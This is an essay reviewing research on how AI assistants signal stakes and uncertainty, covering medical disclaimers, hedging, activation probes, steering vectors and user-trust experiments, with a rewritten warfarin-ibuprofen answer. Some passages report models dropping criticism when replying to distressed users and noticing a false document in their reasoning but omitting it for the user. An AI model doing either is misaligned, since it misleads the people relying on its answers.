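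Luo and colleagues count the similar flagging rates as a shortcoming because they expect a risk-sensitive model to flag more as the stakes rise. A defender of the constant style would reply that a false claim is just as false in study notes, so models should flag it whatever the stakes, and the problem is how often they fail to. With high-stakes requests, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, and they complied with almost every request involving those. Most of the convincing errors would therefore have gone into official material without a warning.

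The experiment measured disclosure and compliance, not headings or tone. An answer would count as flagging the conflict whether it put the correction under a bold "Warning" or mentioned it in the last line. Luo and colleagues also used no system prompt, so an assistant product built on the same model might behave differently.

### Referrals and disclaimers

The evidence of change is clearer in answers to medical questions. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) used 227 questions that real patients had sent to online doctors. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of them as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. On 5 July 2025, the researchers put every question to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. They graded the strongest warning in each answer on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer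 to an instruction to get medical help urgently.

All four models gave stronger warnings as urgency rose. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions did not plainly tell the patient to see a doctor, compared with 131 of the 748 answers to the other questions.

The models differed in how readily they told people to hurry. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87 answers, and since only 40 patients were in the high-urgency group, at least 47 of those answers went to other patients. GPT-4o did so in 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency questions, so at least 19 high-urgency patients did not get this advice from it. These counts are approximate because GPT-4o also graded the answers, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

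This is the best evidence that assistants respond to stakes, but the change was mostly in content. Defenders of a constant style also want the recommendation to change, for example from "rest at home" to "go to the emergency department". Reis and colleagues also measured answer length, which had almost no correlation with the strength of the warning (−0.04).

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 models, three times each, between February and April 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional or can't replace one, so "Ask your doctor" did not qualify.

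| Year of model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, DeepSeek V2.5, V3 and R1 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The first row depends on a single model, and most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. But the direction of the trend is hard to doubt, since GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

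Disclaimers did not become more common as the stakes of medical questions rose. Across all the models, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and 12.6% of those about mental health, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medicines and their interactions. A question about ibuprofen and warfarin would fall into the last group. With medical images, however, models gave more disclaimers for more dangerous findings. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one to 34% of its answers about all mammograms and 52% of those about the most suspicious ones. Sharma and colleagues also report that image disclaimers fell to 1.05% in 2025, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which range from 26% to 69% depending on the type of image.

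They also found that models which interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). "I am not a doctor" is equally true of accurate and inaccurate models, so dropping it is not good calibration in the way that dropping a hedge might be. Both trends may simply reflect newer models.

Reis and colleagues' results differ from the earlier study's mainly because they used a different definition. They counted advice to see a doctor and found it in 97% of answers, including some from models that rarely gave a disclaimer in the earlier study. The missing disclaimer may not matter much to readers, because a referral at least gives them somewhere to check.

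The prompt also affects how often disclaimers appear. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7% or fewer of answers about mammograms from three 2024 versions of the same model. A partial update, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), covered later models, including ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4, all from 2025. It found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Disclaimers evidently haven't disappeared, and the 0.97% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people see one.

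A disclaimer would be most useful on the answers most likely to cause harm. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) used ten invented cases to test whether those answers carried disclaimers more often. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case were potentially harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer. Ten cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

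### Words for doubt

Hedges matter more than disclaimers for calibration because they concern the particular claim. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They queried Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B on 30 and 31 May 2026. They asked each question once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

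Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 2.1% of them used words like "definitely", and the rest were mostly plain statements or had a weak qualifier such as "likely", which Sadi and colleagues didn't count as a hedge. Plain statements can still mislead, since Rathi and colleagues found that people relied on them more than on strongly confident ones.

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but unhedged answers were still unreliable. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

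When a detail was missing, the models asked for it only about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and only 27 of their 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated the model's assumption. Defenders of a constant style want assistants to ask or to state their assumptions, but current assistants don't reliably do either.

Some models ask users many more questions than others. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, posed 100 questions to models about decisions such as leaving a partner or investing an inheritance. GPT-4o, from 2024, asked no questions in 42.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's chat model asked at least six in 61.0%. The models asked more questions about open dilemmas than about clear crises, such as violence by a partner, which suggests that they were responding to uncertainty more than to severity. This is sensible, because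 someone in danger needs a clear instruction more than they need questions.

Sadi and colleagues did not vary the stakes of their factual questions, but they also asked 50 questions about everyday dangers, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a safety caveat in 90.8% of answers to users who said nothing about themselves, and the rate was no lower for users who claimed to be physicians. So these models reliably added caution when the subject was dangerous, but seldom when their own answers were wrong. However, the study did not include a comparison set of harmless questions, so a model that added caveats to everything would have produced the same figure.

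Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil varied the stakes in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026). They gave nine models lists of numbers representing a predicted probability, and the models had to describe that probability with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The numbers might concern floods, cancer or a severe drug reaction (high stakes), a bet (medium stakes), or restaurants or the northern lights (low stakes). Most of the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, but one was GPT-5.4.

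Stakes had no systematic effect on how well the phrases matched the numbers. However, the score only measured whether stronger phrases went with higher probabilities, so a model that used a graver phrase for every cancer risk would have scored just as well if it kept the phrases in order. GPT-5.4's answers are better evidence on whether stakes change the wording, because it used one fixed phrase for each level of probability and the context made little difference. On this task, it used "likely" in the same way for a tumour and a restaurant, which is what Jeffrey recommended for scientists.

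Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that an earlier study, by Jackson and colleagues (2025), found that language models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. This is compatible with Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' own finding, because they made their models choose a phrase and gave them no way to decline. If the earlier pattern persists in ordinary conversation, models will give the least help in understanding a risk to the people it could harm most.

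Hedging also depends on the product the model runs in. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 11,000 real Google queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words in answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. The share fell to 1.5% when the same model could search the web, and it was 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results.

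The first drop is partly due to length. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it, so a typical answer contained about two tentative words either way. A typical AI Overview contained fewer than one, but it also came from a different model, so search may not be the reason. Fewer tentative words would also be appropriate if search made the answers more accurate, but Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether it did.

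They compared subjects such as technology and history, not levels of risk. But they cite an audit by Hu and colleagues (2026) of questions about pregnancy and baby care, where the stakes are often high. The audit found that AI Overviews and Google's highlighted snippets rarely included medical safeguards.

### Headings, bullets and tone

None of these studies counts headings, bullets or bold type at different levels of risk, or measures whether answers become warmer or more formal as the stakes rise. They therefore don't show whether assistants change their style, as distinct from their advice, when the stakes are high.

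Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, told eight models to write 80 to 150 words of plain prose without lists or headers, so that each sentence could be classified. On the same topics, they sometimes asked for expert opinion and sometimes for the model's own view. The models could change how they wrote when the prompt invited it, though to different degrees. But phrases like "I think" could become much more common without a matching change in how much opinion the answer contained. Counting bold warnings could mislead in the same way if the words in bold were no more informative than before.

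The 227 patient questions would be good for comparing formatting across levels of urgency, since Reis and colleagues have already sorted them by urgency and collected the answers. The comparison would have to allow for subject. For example, none of the 27 questions about skin problems were highly urgent, so a difference in the use of bullets might reflect the subject more than the urgency. The paired requests about study notes and hospital protocols would be less suitable, because people expect headings in a protocol whatever the stakes.

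### Failing to notice or failing to act

If a model writes a hospital protocol the way it writes private notes, it may not have detected the difference in stakes, which calls for better detection. Or it may have detected the difference and written the same way anyway, which calls for different training or instructions.

Models sometimes leave out things they have evidently worked out. In a separate multiple-choice test, Luo and colleagues compared the models' written reasoning, which chat apps often hide, with the short justification meant for the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the conflict with the false document substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the omissions may be due to the justification's limit of two to four sentences.

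Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a similar gap in moral judgments. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on posts by people describing their own conduct, such as a juror who had concealed a grudge against the defendant. Each model first evaluated the "narrator" and then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. When replying to the user, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgments they had made about the narrator. Telling the models that the user had been feeling lonely, distressed or otherwise emotional widened the gap for most of them.

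The second request wasn't for a judgment, so some of that silence may have been ordinary tact. The study also didn't vary the stakes. But high-stakes conversations are often emotional, and an assistant that withholds criticism from a distressed user might also soften a warning the user needs.

These two studies concern detecting a false claim or bad conduct. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings to find out whether it detects the stakes themselves.

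### Reading stakes from a model's activations

As a language model processes a message, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. A probe is a small program that reads some property of the message from those numbers. In one simple version, the probe averages the activations across the message to get a single list, *h*, and computes

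score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers find *w* and *b* by training the probe on messages that they have already labelled as high-stakes or low-stakes. The language model itself doesn't change.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, using the activations at layer 31 of 80. They had GPT-4o write the training messages and removed those that a simple word count could classify too easily. A probe that only detected dramatic language would misclassify one low-stakes message, in which a user complains that everyone is starving and in agony because the group can't decide where to have dinner.

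McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on quite different material, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. Their best type, the attention probe, learns to give some words more weight than others. On the datasets they used during development, it scored a randomly chosen high-stakes message above a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 95% of the time. It needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model doing the same job, because it uses activations that already exist.

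McKenzie and colleagues set the probe's alarm threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes messages caused false alarms. At that setting, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes messages. The best language model they tested as a detector caught 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models are good enough to work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

In the earlier invented example, a special style increased checking only if the assistant recognised more than 29% of high-stakes questions, or more than 67% once readers had grown used to it. A detection rate of 43% is above the first threshold but below the second, so even on these assumptions it isn't clear that such a detector would help.

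The real rate could be lower, because McKenzie and colleagues left out messages whose stakes were ambiguous. It could also be higher, because training on as few as 32 messages from the intended setting improved the probes significantly. But a probe can't detect a danger if nothing in the conversation indicates it.

The probes show that Llama's activations contain information about stakes, but not that Llama uses this information when it writes. The probes are trained separately and may pick out a pattern that has no influence on the answer. McKenzie and colleagues also found more direct evidence that models can recognise stakes. They asked several language models to classify each message, and the larger ones did better overall than the probes.

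So if an assistant doesn't change its style when a request openly mentions an emergency department's protocol, it seems more likely that it detected the high stakes but didn't act on them than that it failed to detect them. This isn't proven, because Luo and colleagues tested different models and did not check whether those models could tell the two versions of each request apart. Running a probe on both versions would help to settle it. If the probe's scores differed but the answers didn't, better detection alone would be of little use.

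A lack of change may also be what developers want, as some of their instructions favour one style whatever the stakes.

### Turning caution up and down

A stronger test of whether a model uses such information is to alter its activations and see whether the answer changes. Cahyono and Subramanian tried this, in a small part of their 2025 study, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They recorded its activations for 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts and subtracted one average from the other:

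*v* = (average for high-stakes prompts) − (average for low-stakes prompts)

The result, *v*, is a "high-stakes direction" in the model's activations. While the model was answering a new prompt, Cahyono and Subramanian replaced its activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5). They report that adding *v* on low-stakes prompts made the answers more cautious, with more disclaimers and words such as "carefully". Subtracting it on high-stakes prompts made the answers more confident and directive, and larger values of *α* had larger effects.

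If this is right, a developer could adjust an assistant's caution without rewriting its instructions. But the evidence is very thin. Cahyono and Subramanian give no numbers for the effect, such as how many answers changed or how much more often disclaimers appeared.

The paper's printed examples are also odd. In one, the user asks whether a 20-minute walk or some stretching would be better, and the model with *v* added advises them to think about their long-term finances before buying a laptop. This answer is more cautious, but it doesn't address the question. In another, the user asks about leaving a stable job to become an artist, and even the answer without *v* tells them to leave an abusive partner. Either the model was failing badly or the researchers paired the wrong prompts and answers.

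The laptop answer suggests another problem, which is that *v* might represent the subjects of the prompts as much as the stakes. This could happen if the high-stakes prompts were mostly about money, jobs and relationships, and the low-stakes ones about walks and snacks. The researchers could have tested this by using pairs of prompts on the same subject, like the two requests about chest wounds. They could also have added a random direction the same size as *v*, to see whether any large disturbance makes this model ramble about being careful.

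Even a clean result would not show which style an assistant should use. The words that became more common, such as "carefully" and "thoughtfully", are typical of solemn prose, which a reader may mistake for doubt. The experiment also gives no evidence that adding *v* would make the model's warnings plainer.

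## Which high-stakes designs help people decide

Words such as "carefully" make an answer more cautious without telling the reader what to do. A useful high-stakes style would need to be more concrete. The assistant could put the action first, ask a clarifying question, state exactly what is uncertain, replace vague words with numbers, give reasons the answer may be wrong, name a source to check and explain when to seek help. Most of these are content more than tone or formatting, so an assistant with a constant style could use them too.

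### The blood-thinner answer, rewritten

Suppose someone writes that they take warfarin and asks whether they can have ibuprofen for a headache. The plain answer was "Take paracetamol instead, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely with your medicine." With all seven elements, it might become:

> Don't take ibuprofen. Take paracetamol instead, at the dose on the packet. If you've hit your head, or the headache is sudden and severe, go to an emergency department now, because it could be a bleed in the brain. Ask a pharmacist before taking paracetamol if you have liver problems or take anything else that contains it. Among people prescribed a blood thinner and an ibuprofen-type drug, about 4 or 5 in 100 had a major bleed in a year, compared with about 2 in 100 on the blood thinner alone. I don't know how much risk a single tablet adds. This advice could be wrong for you if a doctor who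 knows about your blood thinner prescribed the ibuprofen. You can check it with a pharmacist or on the NHS page about ibuprofen for adults.

| Element | Where it appears | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Action first | "Don't take ibuprofen" | Reaching people who stop after one line |
| When to seek help | A head injury, or a sudden and severe headache | Limiting the harm if this isn't an ordinary headache |
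| Clarifying question | Liver problems and other paracetamol | Finding facts that would change the advice |
| Numbers | 4 or 5 in 100, against 2 in 100 | Showing how large the danger is |
| Specific uncertainty | The risk from a single tablet | Keeping doubt about one figure away from the instruction |
| Reason it may be wrong | A doctor's prescription | Letting the reader recognise an exception |
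| Source | A pharmacist or the NHS page | Making a check quick and likely to find an error |

The clarifying question lowers *p* in the expected-harm formula, *p* × *a* × *H*, which is the chance that the advice is wrong, because the assistant learns about facts that would make it wrong. The advice on when to seek help lowers *H*, the resulting harm, since someone with a bleed gets treatment sooner even if they have already acted on a bad answer. The source and the reason for doubt are meant to lower *a*, the chance that the reader acts without checking. They help most if they discourage people from accepting wrong answers without also discouraging them from accepting right ones.

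The instruction itself has no hedge, because the advice to avoid ibuprofen is well established.

Researchers have tested hedges, sources and opposing reasons on people who saw both right and wrong answers. Comparable tests are harder to find for putting the action first, asking a question and explaining when to seek help, so the case for these depends mostly on reasoning.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

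In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group answered without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with small edits.

In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

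People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. Their final answers were right more often (72.8% compared with 63.9%). General hedges had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant.

An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, people accepted 89.2% of right answers with a hedge and 92.2% of those without one. For wrong answers, the figures were 48.0% and 56.4%. So the hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though the researchers had placed them without regard to whether an answer was right.

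The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. Participants could use any resources they liked, and those in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. A search would tend to show whether an answer was right. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, by contrast, unsure wording may mostly have led people to reject correct answers. Hedges are therefore probably most useful when readers can easily check the answer.

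The experiment also gives some evidence on whether readers will treat answers without a hedge as safe. People in the first-person group rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. If anything, the first-person hedges made people warier of the other answers too. The group with general hedges rejected 32.8%, about the same as the group with no hedges. Each group had about 100 people and the single session lasted about 20 minutes, so these comparisons can't rule out that, over months of use, people would come to treat a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is safe.

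People without any AI scored 74.2%, slightly better than the best hedged group. Nearly all of them searched the internet themselves. The AI in the study was wrong half the time, and few people would keep using an assistant like that, so this result is a poor guide to whether people should use one today. But it shows that the hedges only repaired damage from the AI's errors.

Hedging may also make people less willing to use an assistant. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges and 3.25 without them. A company whose assistant hedged more than its competitors' could lose users to a less careful product, which wouldn't help those users.

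### Disclaimers, coloured text and trust

A general disclaimer is easier to provide than a hedge because a company can print the same one beside every answer. *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. Participants read a chat about the health risks of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

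The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly associated with both ratings. The 55% of participants who failed the attention check may have overlooked the notice, but excluding them didn't change the result. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the notice may have been too generic.

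Everything in the chat was correct, so this result doesn't show that the disclaimer failed to protect anyone. A notice that lowered trust would have made people less willing to believe accurate information. Still, people who barely react to a notice are unlikely to catch an error because of it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, where every answer was false, a warning icon alone didn't lower trust either, but clicking a verification button did.

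Marking individual phrases is more specific. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 IBM employees, who saw an AI's answer beside a reliable source text. In the first experiment, the answer was about Beyoncé's films, and roughly half of it was wrong. The researchers coloured its words or phrases on a scale from red to green, according to how well they matched the source.

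Colouring the answer raised people's trust in the AI system from 2.63 out of 7 with no marks to between 3.21 and 3.62, depending on the design. Five of the six designs also raised trust in the second experiment, which used a medical question and a question about company policy.

Participants trusted the system more when the wrong half of its answer was coloured red. This is reasonable, because a system that points out its own errors deserves more trust than one that hides them. But participants had no decision to make, and someone who trusts the system more might reject every red phrase or still believe some of them, so the result doesn't show whether the colouring would help people decide.

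Do and colleagues also found that people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the marks, while the rest raised theirs. They think this suggests that the marks brought trust closer to the level the system warranted. Some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low ratings to be followed by more ordinary ones. The group that lowered its trust was also small, with 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. The researchers knew where the errors were when they made the marks, whereas a real assistant would sometimes colour its mistakes green.

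A much larger experiment found that highlighting lowered trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some participants saw the AI's low-confidence passages highlighted in orange, and one version also highlighted its high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust in the answers compared with no highlighting, and orange alone lowered it more.

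People who saw the highlighting also clicked fewer links and spent less time on the answers. They seem to have given up on the answer when they saw signs of doubt, while people who saw first-person hedges more often looked for another source. Someone who gave up on an answer about a drug interaction might go back to whatever they believed before they asked.

A change in trust doesn't show that a design helps people decide. Trust can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a second experiment by Greussing and colleagues, 1,059 people saw the same information in one of two forms. Those who saw it appear gradually, with signs that someone was typing, found it more credible than those who saw it all at once under headings, though the typing animation had no bearing on whether the claims about sunscreen were true. A company could also lower trust, for example by making the assistant rude, without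 improving anyone's decisions.

### Sources that few people open

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones. They gave each of 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers, which were right half the time. Each answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to real, mostly accurate web pages. Participants could open the links but could not do any other searches.

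When the AI gave a bare answer, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This is the pattern to look for in a high-stakes design, and few other changes produce it. (People accepted wrong bare answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

The links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave a wrong bare answer, adding links raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. But they also relied less on the AI's errors, which is another reason to measure decisions as well as feelings.

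Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but opened none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Even they got the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were accurate.

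Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, found similar habits among 57 people looking for health information, two-thirds of whom opened no link. One participant was satisfied because the assistant "also pasted source links", but said, "I did not double check it". Reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the friendly and scientific versions of the assistant, though the study was too small to rule out a difference.

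Links can therefore reassure people who don't read them. Li and Aral found that references increased trust in AI search answers and willingness to share them, and that broken or invented references had about the same effect as valid ones. This conflicts with the earlier finding that random citations lowered trust. The effect of references on trust also varied by subject, and it wasn't significant for the questions about healthcare and vaccines.

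The references also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers. So some readers probably used the references to check the answer, while others took them as proof that someone had already checked it. If an assistant gave a false reference on a serious question, it would reassure both groups, and only the readers who check references might discover that it was false.

One way to deal with unopened links is to show the reader the relevant part of the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third against an AI-written explanation.

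| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in correct judgements weren't statistically significant, so the AI explanation looks like a good option on that measure alone. Its drawback appears in the last two rows, which are calculated from the overall rates of acceptance and accuracy. People with the explanation accepted almost every answer. That is a good policy when 70% of answers are right and all mistakes are equally serious, but a bad one when some mistakes could do much more harm, such as wrong answers about warfarin.

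The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. An honest check might have produced better results. But an assistant that defends its own mistaken answer does much the same thing as the AI in this experiment.

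People who checked against the paragraphs rejected some correct answers, possibly because a short extract didn't always contain enough to confirm them. The full text seemed to work best for answers that combined several facts from an article. An assistant could therefore settle the ibuprofen question by quoting the NHS sentence that recommends paracetamol, but should probably send someone with questions about a tenancy agreement to the whole document.

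### Reasons for and against

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations also made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When answers had no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by nearly five. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a right answer without links or an explanation, 71.4% wanted to ask one, but only 28.2% did after a right answer with an explanation.

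Some explanations contradicted the wrong answers they were meant to support. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. Still, the difference suggests that many people, though still a minority, will use evidence against an answer if the explanation includes it.

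An assistant could provide such evidence on purpose. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

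| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when shown reasons on both sides than when shown the answer alone. The summary also improved both results, and the full reasoning did so very slightly, although Palod and colleagues, who report these figures, describe reasons on both sides as the only kind of explanation to do both. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven points. The idea is promising but needs a much larger trial.

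People rated the one-sided explanation as helpful more often than the two-sided one (83.0% compared with 72.4%). An assistant trained on such ratings would tend to give one-sided explanations, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with them.

Arguing both sides suits an open question better than a settled one. If an assistant listed the advantages of taking ibuprofen with warfarin beside the risk of bleeding, it would encourage the patient to reconsider a question that doctors have largely settled. The rewritten answer avoids this by giving only a specific exception that the patient can recognise. The exception also has to be worded narrowly, because "Unless your doctor has prescribed ibuprofen" might reassure someone whose doctor prescribed it years before they started warfarin.

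### Signal words and frequencies

Other fields have long used several levels of warning. ANSI Z535, the American standard for safety signs and labels, uses three signal words for injury hazards. "Danger" marks a hazard that will kill or seriously injure people who don't avoid it. "Warning" marks one that could do so, and "Caution" marks one that could cause a minor or moderate injury.

Michael Wogalter and other researchers on warnings have generally found that people rate "Danger" as more serious than "Warning" or "Caution" but see little difference between those two. An assistant that used all three as bold headings would probably convey only two levels of seriousness. A sentence such as "This can cause bleeding in the brain" is more informative because it names the harm, and readers don't have to learn a scale to understand it.

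Graded warnings can also fail to separate stakes from uncertainty. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, issues yellow, amber and red warnings based on both the likely impact of the weather and its likelihood. A yellow warning may mean minor disruption is likely, or severe disruption is possible but much less likely. Someone deciding whether to drive over a mountain pass needs to know which, so they have to read the text below the colour. A single "high-stakes" label on an AI answer would have the same weakness.

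Medicine leaflets in the European Union grade side effects by frequency alone. "Very common" means at least 1 person in 10, "common" between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, "uncommon" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and "rare" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Patients who read these terms can greatly overestimate their risk. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) tested the terms on 120 heart patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34.2% on average, while those who read the actual figure of 2.5% put it at 8.1%. For pancreatitis, a serious inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimate was 18% among patients who read "rare" and 2.1% among those who read 0.04%.

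The numbers removed most of the exaggeration, though the estimates were still inaccurate. Someone who believes that a statin carries an 18% risk of pancreatitis has a good reason to stop taking it, and may then have a heart attack that the drug would have prevented. An assistant that correctly calls a side effect "common" could cause the same harm.

Numbers can also weaken a warning that should be firm. A patient who reads that 4 or 5 in 100 people on both drugs had a major bleed may notice that more than 95 didn't, and take the ibuprofen. The rewritten answer therefore gives the instruction first and the comparison with 2 in 100 afterwards. For someone who only wants to know what to take, it might be better to leave the numbers out.

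### What the designs cost

The most serious cost is the rejection of correct advice. Suppose a design lowers acceptance of right answers by *x* percentage points and of wrong ones by *y*. As before, let *b* be the benefit of accepting a right answer, *h* the harm of accepting a wrong one and *p* the chance of error. The design pays when

*h* / *b* > (*x* / *y*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a design raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers, *x* and *y* are the sizes of the increases, and the design is worth using when *h* / *b* is below that value. A design that raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones is worth using at any stakes. The table applies this to an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

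| Change | Study | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Pays when *h* / *b* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a first-person hedge | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 92.2% to 89.2% | 56.4% to 48.0% | Above 3.2 |
| Add a general hedge | Kim and colleagues, 2024 | 94.8% to 83.1% | 67.2% to 52.0% | Above 6.9 |
| Add an explanation to a bare answer | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 67.2% to 78.2% | 78.2% to 82.8% | Below 22 |
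| Add links to a bare answer | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 67.2% to 73.4% | 78.2% to 68.2% | Any value |
| Add links to an explained answer | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 78.2% to 79.9% | 82.8% to 76.9% | Any value |
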